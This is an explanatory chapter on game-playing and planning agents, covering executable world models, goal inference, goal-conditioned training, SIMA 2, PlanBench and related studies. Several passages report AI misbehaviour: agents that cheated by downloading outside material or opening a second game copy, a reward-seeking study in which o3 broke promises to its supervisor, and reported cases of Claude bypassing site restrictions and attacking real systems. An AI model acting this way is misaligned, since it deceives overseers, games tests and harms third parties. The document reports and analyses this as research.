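Several of the most successful agents for these games express what they have learned as a program. The agent of Lehrach and colleagues also did this, but it began with written rules, whereas here the agent has only its own observations. It works in a cycle:

1. It records every observation, action and result.
2. It writes a program that predicts the next observation, including whether the level will end.
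3. It replays all the recorded actions through the program and lists the wrong predictions.
4. It revises the program until the predictions match the record.
5. It searches for a plan inside the program, which costs no actions in the game.
6. It carries out the plan one action at a time. If a prediction fails, it abandons the rest of the plan and goes back to the program.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness around this cycle. The language model decides when to experiment, revise the program or plan, and the harness provides tools for each. The program P has the form

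(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

where oₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted next observation. The remaining term, zₜ, holds whatever the agent must remember because the screen may not show it, such as which objects the player has already used.

On level 3 of ls20, for example, the program predicted that the player's symbol would stay orange after the next move, but it turned blue. The harness cancelled the remaining moves, and a replay showed that the program had predicted 138 of the 139 recorded transitions correctly. The model added a rule for the tile that changes colours, and the new program reproduced all 139. A search that tried shorter plans before longer ones found a 15-move solution after reaching 795 distinct states in the program.

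Replaying the whole record matters because a change that fixes the current level can break what the agent learned on earlier ones. When Zeng and colleagues removed the replay tool, the agent made such a change in ar25. Its predictions improved on the current level, but the program went from reproducing 97.7% of the whole record to 65.2%. With the tool, the final program reproduced 99.6%.

A program can also match every observation so far and still be wrong. In ls20, the player can refuel at certain places, but only once at each. A program that treats these places as reusable will predict correctly until the player returns to one. In a version of Schema without checks during play, the agent assumed the places were reusable, continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction and ran out of energy.

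*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reported an early agent of this kind in May. On the 25 public games, it scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, completing 15 games, and 41.29% with GPT-5.4, completing eight. These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 0.43%, because the public games are easier than the hidden ones.

Giving the agent a computer also gave it ways to cheat. In an earlier version of the setup, one agent appears to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another appears to have opened a second copy of the game where it could try moves without them counting. Rodionov discarded the results from the vulnerable versions, blocked general internet access and removed the games' names before running the reported tests.

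Schema did considerably better. The table compares it with ordinary coding harnesses, which also let the models run code and keep notes.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

With Fable 5, Schema completed all 183 levels using 57% as many total actions as the human baseline. These were again the public games, so the result doesn't measure how Schema would do on the hidden ones.

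Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on different kinds of game. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules and few lives. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it, and lost 34 lives instead of 96. At maximum effort, the model won all 21 with Schema and 19 without it.

MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, tests whether an agent can still use a rule long after learning it. After about 2,600 actions, the agent learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it used this rule to plan a 38-move route through a new room, and every prediction was correct. By then the harness had performed at least 20 *compactions*, in which a summary replaces the older part of a conversation, but the agent still had the rule because it was in the program.

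### Inferring the goal from the end of a level

An agent can't search for a solution until its program can recognise one, but in these games it learns that it has succeeded only when a level ends. If a level ends after the 37th action, for example, the goal was true in the final state and false in every earlier one. So if the agent has identified the states correctly, it can rule out any proposed goal that was true before the final state.

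Suppose that an agent playing a game like ls20 considers three goals:

| What happens | Enter the box | Step on the plus sign | Enter the box with a matching symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player enters the box with the wrong symbol, and the level continues | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| The player steps on the plus sign, which turns the symbol, and the level continues | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
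| The player enters the box with the matching symbol, and the level ends | Ruled out | Ruled out | Confirmed so far |

The evidence still fits a fourth goal: to step on the plus sign and then enter the box. A level in which the symbol needs two turns would distinguish the third goal from the fourth. Opus had this problem in ka59, where its wrong theory had worked on level 1. An agent should therefore keep several possible goals after its first success and look for a situation that distinguishes them.

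An agent can't return to a completed level to run an experiment it missed, so it depends on its record of that level. Schema's replay tool checks whether the program predicts both the movements within each level and the level's end. Rodionov's agent also checks whether its planner can solve each completed level from the beginning inside the program.

Until it first succeeds, the agent has to infer the goal from clues. For example, a box containing a shape that also appears at the edge of the screen is a plausible target. Banwait's software looks for such clues and attaches a confidence level and a test to each guess. In the game ls20, it assigned 75% confidence to the box being the goal, and its proposed test was to bring the right object to the box and see whether the level ended.

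These guesses are often wrong. Banwait's agent correctly identified the player's character in only six of 14 cases on games that Banwait had not used to develop it. An agent should therefore test a guess with as few actions as possible before building a long plan on it. Banwait's agent changed its stated goal a median of eight times on levels it never completed, compared with once on levels it completed.

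### Which part of the method matters

The success of these agents doesn't show that they needed a program. In July, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a simpler agent. The first had to keep a written description of the rules. The second also had to maintain a program, and the third was regularly prompted to simplify it. The fourth added a fixed structure for the program and tools for replaying the record. All four could run Python at any time. The table gives their RHAE on the public games. The GPT-5.6 Sol results come from a later version of the agent.

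| Model and effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

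The choice of model and the amount of thinking usually mattered more than the version of the agent. Requiring a program helped in only one of the four main settings. Simplifying the program helped in three, but lowered the score of the weakest combination of model and effort, perhaps because that agent kept reorganising rules it hadn't yet understood.

The verification agent came first in every comparison, but it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the text agent, weighted by price. Some of its leads are too small to mean much, because each agent played each game only once. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the verification agent scored 4.8% on the game r11l, while the text agent scored 90.6%. A gap that large in one game changes a 25-game average by more than three points, and the verification agent led by only 2.3 points in that setting.

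Zeng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions:

| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the record | 62.3% |
| Without planning tools | 59.2% |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checks during play | 52.4% |

Both studies are consistent with the idea that a program is useful mainly when the agent tests it, although their results seem to conflict. In Rodionov's study, programs without replay tools had no clear advantage over text. Schema scored 14 points lower when prose replaced its program, but the agent that kept the program and had no checks during play did even worse. The agent without checks took 58% of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had already failed.

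Planning tools can reduce the number of actions an agent takes even when its program already passes every check. On level 5 of ls20, the agent without these tools started with a program that passed all 252 checks, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. The complete version of the agent took 65.

Comparing the studies gives another reason to doubt that a program is essential. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 96.7% with Schema and 96.0% with Rodionov's text agent, while Zeng and colleagues measured 62.3% for the same model in an ordinary coding harness. Rodionov's agent also ran in a coding harness, but with instructions to describe the rules and prompts to analyse its failures. The setups differ in other ways, so we can't tell how much each instruction contributed. Still, the gap between Schema and the ordinary coding harness is poor evidence that Schema's program caused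 the improvement.

Text can also be nearly as precise as code. When GPT-6 Astra played without tools, it kept notes in its own shorthand, with coordinates for each control and ordered lists of changes. Written notes may be enough for a strong model in a short game, but a program is probably more useful in a long one. After about 20,000 actions in MazeBench, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while a version that used prose had 6,133 lines of notes.

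### Whether perception is the bottleneck

Banwait argues that agents fail at these games mainly because they can't make sense of the grid, and that they plan well once they can. A language model that receives the grid as 4,096 numbers has to work out which cells form an object and which objects touch. Banwait's software does this with ordinary code and reports measurable facts, such as the distance between two objects, separately from guesses about what the objects are for.

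The most striking evidence comes from the first level of ls20, which Gemini 3.1 Pro played with four kinds of input:

| Input | Actions |
|---|---|
| Grid of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| Picture | 12–24 |
| Picture and description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

This was a single trial, however, and the final improvement came from code rather than from a better view of the grid. In another test, the model failed a harder level from pictures alone but solved it in six actions when it was also given a description. That description included the game's mechanics, so the model no longer had to work out the rules or interpret the picture.

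Banwait's full runs provide weaker support. On the public games, the agent scored 59.4% without the perception software's descriptions and maps and 63.5% with them, a difference that one or two games could explain. In the run without them, 72% of the lost points came from levels the agent never completed. Banwait attributes these failures to misperception, but the agent's mistakes included declaring a solvable level impossible, which could equally result from a wrong rule.

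ARC Prize, by contrast, takes an earlier experiment as evidence that perceiving the grid does not limit the models. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that let it analyse its history in Python. This isn't conclusive either, because a model with Python can write code to find the objects instead of perceiving them directly.

Better perception probably helps most when the model is small or can't run code. Banwait's agent, which used an open-weight model on a single graphics card, scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the competition's first stage. Among other improvements, giving the agent a permanent place to store its goals, plans, hypotheses and findings raised its score on those games from 6.06 to 10.98. The version that scored 16.53 added perception software but also changed the agent's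 memory, so perception may not account for all of the last increase.

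## Training agents for goals they have not met

The thirteen-entry policy for three blocks works only as long as the goal stays the same. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as a second input:

π(a | s, g)

A goal-conditioned policy gives the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. In practice the policy is a trained network, and its developers hope it will also choose good actions for goals that were not in its training. A language model is also a goal-conditioned policy, since its prompt contains the goal.

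### Learning from failed attempts

Such a policy is hard to train by trial and error because early successes are rare. Ten blocks have so many arrangements that an agent moving at random will almost never finish in the one it was aiming for. *Hindsight relabelling* gets round this by treating whatever the agent reached as its goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known version in 2017 and used it to train simulated robot arms to push, slide and lift objects.

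Suppose an agent has three moves for the three-block task, in which C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. It gets a reward of 0 for a move that meets the goal and −1 otherwise.

| Move | Result | Reward for the original goal | Reward for the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | All three blocks are on the table | −1 | −1 |
| A onto B | A is on B, and C is on the table | −1 | −1 |
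| C onto A | C is on A, and A is on B | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, the agent would have got the same rewards for moving C back and forth. If we change the goal to "C on A and A on B", the moves it made are the shortest correct plan. Training can then make the agent more likely to repeat each move when it is in the same state and has the new goal.

The attempt also contains shorter successes, such as getting all three blocks onto the table in one move. If an attempt of n moves never visits the same state twice, pairing each state with every later one gives n(n + 1)/2 examples, which is 6 for three moves and 1,275 for fifty.

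Relabelling works because an action, such as moving block A onto block B, has the same effect whatever the agent's goal. But it can mislead an agent when outcomes depend partly on chance. If a clumsy swing knocks the blocks into a useful arrangement once in a hundred tries, that try becomes an example of how to reach the arrangement, and the other 99 become examples for different goals. The swing then looks far more reliable than it is. Relabelling also provides no examples for states that the agent never reaches, such as a tower of ten blocks.

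### Practising on generated tasks

Relabelling adds goals but doesn't change the rules. In 2021, DeepMind's XLand also varied the surroundings and the games. A program generated three-dimensional playgrounds and gave agents goals built from simple relations, such as being near a purple cube. It picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage. The final agents had each practised on about 3.4 million tasks, and they could make progress in handwritten games outside their training, such as hide and seek.

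AdA, a DeepMind agent from 2023, also had to cope with hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. It had several tries at each task and remembered the earlier ones, so it could experiment at first and use what it learned in later tries. It adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did.

Every task had the same physics and controls, and its goal came from the same short list of relations. XLand therefore mainly tested new goals, and AdA's hidden rules were new combinations of a familiar kind. Neither agent could have followed an instruction like "build a shelter", because neither could represent it. Later agents built on language models do not have that restriction.

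### SIMA 2 in familiar and unfamiliar games

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a small Gemini model to play 3D games as people do, using the screen, keyboard and mouse. The model trained in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. Most of its training data came from human players. Some followed live instructions from a partner, while others played freely and described afterwards what they had done, which is hindsight relabelling by hand. The team also automatically checked the recordings for moments when a player had completed a task, and used those moments to create practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

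The tests covered different levels of novelty:

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The ten training environments | Starting states and tasks | About twice the success rate of the earlier SIMA 1, and close to that of experienced players |
| ASKA, a Viking survival game | The game | More than ten percentage points above SIMA 1 |
| Minecraft | The game, though Gemini had read about it | More than ten percentage points above SIMA 1, with successes in 26 of 50 kinds of task |

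For comparison, people who had never played these games completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks on their first attempts. The SIMA Team suggest their agent is approaching this level but caution against a direct comparison. People often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. With more time, people would probably have done much better.

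ASKA counts as a new domain, but like the training games, it involves gathering materials, crafting tools and using menus. The Gunk, an adventure game with an unusual suction tool, is less like the training games. SIMA 2 worked out from an on-screen prompt that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the tool. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game with a person giving it instructions.

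Without the training in games, the same small Gemini model succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger one in 7.0%. But the training lowered the small model's scores in other areas, by 8% in programming, 15% in competition mathematics and 20% in science, relative to their original levels. The loss in science would matter in an agent that has to reason about unfamiliar situations, although the paper calls all these losses minor.

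SIMA 2 could also practise without human examples. One Gemini model proposed tasks in ASKA, and another watched videos of the attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first passed fewer than a quarter and eventually passed them all. This evidence is limited because the model that measured the improvement also provided the rewards, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scored highly. Better evidence is that after practising on proposed tasks, the agent got much further in the game under a person's instructions and built a shelter within an hour, although ASKA was no longer a new domain for it by then.

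Practice can carry over to other surroundings too. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates playable worlds, and then improved on most of its test tasks in natural scenes. These tasks mainly involved finding something and walking to it.

### A million training environments

Developers now train agents in about a million environments, according to Lambert (2026) in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on training language models. Many such environments are synthetic. For example, a language model might write an imitation booking system with a database, a set of tools and a program that checks whether the agent booked the right flight.

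Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning now takes more computing than the initial training on text. The developers of the model Beam used 6,144 processors for just under four weeks of initial training, then about 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much processor time and included more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

A million environments may cover far fewer domains. A thousand simulated shops with different stock, for example, may all work by the same rules, so an agent that does well in another such shop has only handled a new instance of the same domain. To find out whether variety helps in new domains, researchers have to leave whole domains out of training.

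### Ten planning domains and two new ones

Belcamino and colleagues did this in January 2026, on a much smaller scale. They generated 40,000 planning tasks, 4,000 from each of ten PDDL domains, and solved them with a classical planner. They kept a fifth of the examples for validation and used the rest to train Qwen-3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to write a plan from the domain and instance files. They tested it on 100 new instances from each training domain and 250 from each of two new domains, Rover and Briefcase.

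They also trained three variants to find out what the model had learned. In the first, random symbols replaced all the names in each example, with new symbols every time. The second used a shorter notation for plans, without step numbers and brackets. The third started from an early version of the second and continued training with reinforcement learning, using the validator VAL to check its plans. The table shows the percentage of valid plans.

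| Domain | Standard | Random symbols | Short notation | Validator reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocks | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
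| **Average of the ten** | **82.9** | **71.4** | **72.2** | **78.1** |
| Rover and Briefcase (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model had learned something general about planning notation. In the new domains, its plans had correct syntax and the right kinds of object in each action, and they seldom broke a precondition. But they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. In search terms, the model could produce legal moves but had no useful estimate of the distance to the goal.

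The validator reward didn't fix this. It gave a plan 1 point for reaching the goal, 0.1 for following the rules without reaching it, and −0.1 for breaking a precondition. The standard model also wandered, though it had never received that reward, so the 0.1 is probably not the cause.

Changing the notation without changing the task had large effects in some domains. Removing step numbers and brackets lowered the success rate with blocks from 90% to 4%, and using random symbols lowered the rate in Maintenance from 98% to zero. A model that had learned general methods for these domains should not be so sensitive to notation. But results with blocks varied during standard training too, from 96% after one pass through the data to 50% after two and 90% after three. Part of these differences may therefore come from unstable training.

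The zeros probably reflect a true success rate near zero, because a model that succeeded even 1.2% of the time in a new domain would fail 250 times in a row only about 5% of the time. It is less certain that the result holds for other models and other training, since the experiment included only one model, one run of each variant and two new domains. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that planning skills might transfer with a larger model or many more training domains. Their model also learned to write plans directly, without first trying out moves in text as a reasoning model does. Much larger models can plan even when random strings replace the familiar names.

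SIMA 2 also trained in ten environments, yet it had some success in new ones. Its new games had more in common with its training games, and it started from a more capable model. Its developers also mixed general text and images into the training so that it would keep what it had already learned. Any of these could explain the difference. The Belcamino study is good evidence that thousands of examples per domain don't by themselves produce a general planner, but it can't show that language models are unable to become general planners.

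### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can keep its skill in a new situation but use it for the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In a 2022 study, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the right end of the level.

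In every CoinRun training level, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so training did not favour getting the coin. A player of an unexplained game faces a similar ambiguity after completing one level. The remedy in CoinRun is to put the coin in different places during training. Langosco and colleagues found that doing this in even a small share of levels helped a lot.

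This remedy requires someone to notice that two goals coincide and to create situations where they differ. Researchers could not have found the problem from the agent's success rate in the training levels. Nor could they have determined from a lower success rate in new levels whether the agent had lost its skill or was pursuing a different goal, so they had to look at where it went.

### Learning to please the grader

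One alternative goal fits the training data of every agent that learns by reinforcement: to get a high score from the *grader*, the program that scores its attempts. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model behaves just like one that wants to help its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed:

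1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional world. In that world the grader prefers one of two equally good coding styles, and users prefer the other.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared their styles.

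If f is a style, the basic measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where R is how often the model uses f. Suppose that the first copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to set the two parties against each other, because a model that learned only about the grader might adopt its style on the assumption that users wanted it too. The researchers tested the method on models that they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

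They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more. In another experiment, which used honesty in place of coding style, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
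|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by 68. The late version could be very honest, but only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

This is strong evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, at least on tasks like these. It doesn't show how the released o3 would behave, since that model did have safety training. The effect may also depend on the model or the amount of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

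Varying the training tasks solved the problem in CoinRun but may not prevent reward-seeking. When the coin moves, an agent that always goes to the end of the level scores badly, but a reward-seeking agent would go wherever the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with further training, because following the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments.

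Varied training could add to the advantage of general strategies. If a developer divides a million training attempts evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be useful in 100,000 attempts. With 10,000 environments, it can be useful in only 100. A strategy that works everywhere can be useful in all million attempts in both cases.

Training on varied tasks should discourage narrow tricks, which is what a developer wants for an agent that will face new goals. But "do what the user asked" and "do what the grader rewards" are both general strategies, and variety alone doesn't favour the first. The grader's mistakes could make the second more likely, because training favours it whenever the grader rewards something the user didn't want.

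### Limits as part of the goal

Someone who asks a robot for a tower of blocks usually also wants it to leave the rest of the table alone. The full goal is to reach a certain state without doing certain things on the way. In PDDL, such a limit can be written as a precondition, which a planner can't break. But an agent that uses a computer can ignore most of the limits placed on it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In several, it worked around a restriction, such as a fee for access to data or a limit on one of its tools, when it should have stopped. In others, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

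Anthropic, assessing its own product, judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September, in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

Those earlier incidents also show that a model can pursue a task without respecting its limits. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but noted that they kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, though in some cases they tried to stop altogether. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated doesn't fully explain the models' actions. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still attacked.

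Training that rewards only the final result could encourage such behaviour, though Anthropic's findings don't establish that it was the cause. Suppose a task can be completed only by going round a restriction. Two of eight attempts do so and score 1, while six stop at the restriction and score 0. With the weighting described for reasoning models, the two get +0.75 and the six get −0.25, so training makes stopping less likely. An agent trained this way treats a restriction as an obstacle to plan around, like a missing file. If the checker instead gave 1 for stopping and 0 for the workaround, attempts that stopped would get +0.25 and those that used the workaround would get −0.75. But the checker would have to recognise the workaround, which is harder than checking the final state.

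Testing whether an agent respects limits is also hard. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched.

An agent's guess about the purpose of a test seems to affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that this was an evaluation, its success rate hardly changed. Telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. An agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work, while one that thinks the test is about restrictions might respect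 them only for that reason.

Developers can make some limits work more like preconditions by enforcing them outside the model, for example by withholding a password or blocking a website. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its October findings. This protects real websites during tests, but an agent that books flights or fills in forms for its users needs access to those sites.

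## Testing whether an agent planned or remembered

A valid plan for the three-block task doesn't show that an agent planned, because the task and its answer are in textbooks. The agent could have remembered the plan, remembered a general strategy for stacking blocks, or compared possible moves until it found a sequence that worked. Each of these can produce the same three moves, so researchers need tests on which an agent that only remembers would do worse than one that plans.

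### A test in six steps

The procedure below suits agents that receive the rules and the goal. Each step removes one explanation for success but leaves others.

| Step | What success then rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generate new instances | The agent copied a stored answer | It may know a method that works only in this domain |
| Vary their size | The agent can handle only small, common cases | Large instances can be easy, and long answers invite slips |
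| Obfuscate the names | The agent relied on words such as "stack" | It may recognise the domain from its structure |
| Verify every plan with a program such as VAL | The plan only looks right | How the agent found it |
| Compare with a strong classical planner | The tasks were trivial | Whether the two used similar amounts of computing |
| Inspect the reasoning | The agent openly identified a familiar task | It may have recognised the task without writing so |

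Old tasks leave a lot of doubt about whether an agent planned or remembered. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine language models 93 tasks from planning competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The two best models solved 63.4%, but the tasks had been public for at least a decade. Even models that didn't reason before answering did well in the lift domain, so Goebel and Zips suspected that it was in the training data. Testing on random new instances removes the worry about stored answers, but it doesn't show that a model could handle different rules. Belcamino and colleagues' small model solved most new instances in the domains it was trained on but none in two new domains.

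Obfuscation replaces every meaningful name with a random string and leaves the logic alone. The action that moves one block onto another might then look like this:

```
(:action qvx
  :parameters (?x ?y ?z)
  :precondition (and (wob ?x ?y) (tif ?x) (tif ?z)
                     (not (= ?x ?z)))
  :effect (and (wob ?x ?z) (tif ?y)
               (not (wob ?x ?y)) (not (tif ?z))))
```

A classical planner handles this exactly as it handles the original. Someone who knows the blocks domain well might still recognise it from the pattern of preconditions and effects, and so might a language model.

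VAL can confirm that a plan is valid, but it can't confirm that a task is unsolvable. Testers can still cover unsolvable tasks by including ones they already know to be impossible, such as putting block A on B, B on C and C on A.

Besides looking for familiar names, the last step of a planning test can compare attempts in which the model recognised the domain with attempts in which it didn't. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) takes a similar approach with models that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. It finds the point where a model's reasoning names a well-known test function, then measures how quickly the model's answers improve from there. Recognising the functions helped less when they were disguised.

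### PlanBench and the argument that language models can't plan

*PlanBench* (2022), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, introduced the best-known set of such tests. Its standard blocks tasks have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names with real but misleading words, so picking up a block becomes "attack". The table shows early results for models that received no worked example.

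| Planner | Blocks | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview, an early reasoning model | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Fast Downward, a classical planner | 100% | 100% |

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) concluded from results before o1 that language models retrieve approximate plans from memory. It also argued on theoretical grounds that a model can't be reasoning in a principled way when it answers, because it takes a constant time to produce each token however hard the question is. It held that claims to the contrary confused knowledge about planning with an executable plan. For example, a model can list what a wedding needs, but the hard part is fitting the steps together so that none interferes with another.

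They also did not think that models could fix their plans by criticising them. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, it did worse than when it answered once, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones.

They proposed an *LLM-Modulo* system, in which the language model writes a candidate plan, other programs called critics test it, and their objections go into the next prompt. If the critics are sound, the system never returns an invalid plan. It may still fail to find a valid one, because that depends on what the model suggests. The model can also help write the domain's rules, which people then correct.

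The theoretical argument has lost most of its force, since reasoning models can spend more tokens on harder tasks. Kambhampati's group acknowledged the change within months. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, described o1 as an approximate reasoner, but found that it was still unreliable:

- When random strings replaced the misleading words, o1-preview's success on the disguised blocks tasks fell further, to 37.3%.
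- On 110 undisguised tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%.
- It recognised only 27 of 100 impossible tasks and wrote a complete but invalid plan for 54 of them.

PlanBench is now too easy to distinguish the best models from classical planners. La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% of PlanBench tasks without help, whether or not they were disguised. The proposal to check every plan has held up better than the claim that models can't produce one, because a model that is right 97% of the time can still get the next plan wrong.

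### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles of varying size to see where the models fail. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a block-stacking puzzle and a river crossing. In the river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is present.

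Accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models used fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Supplying the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that carry over to larger problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, raised three objections:

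- *Output limits.* Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens to write. Thirteen discs therefore need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid an overlong answer.
- *Impossible tasks.* With a boat for three, the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study counted these instances as failures.
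- *A harder question than necessary.* The prompt for the blocks puzzle asked for the fewest moves, while the checker accepted any valid plan.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded. He ran only a few trials, and the result is weak evidence of planning because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model can remember.

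Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper, removing the largest Hanoi puzzles and the impossible river crossings but keeping their main conclusion. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had collapsed at seven or eight discs, far below the output limit, as Lawsen accepts. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, and the first error typically came within the first 100.

These early errors show that the output limit wasn't the main problem, but they don't show that the models lacked a plan. Even an agent with a complete plan will often fail early in a long task if it makes a mistake in 1% of its moves. Supplying the method didn't help, which also suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a plan, since they no longer needed to find one. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs and fewer than 50 with twelve.

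Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, each prompt gave the model the current position and asked for only the next few moves. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of the answers can't have been the only cause of failure.

In the river crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved instances with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair row back, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. This simple routine doesn't work with a boat for three. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a task needs.

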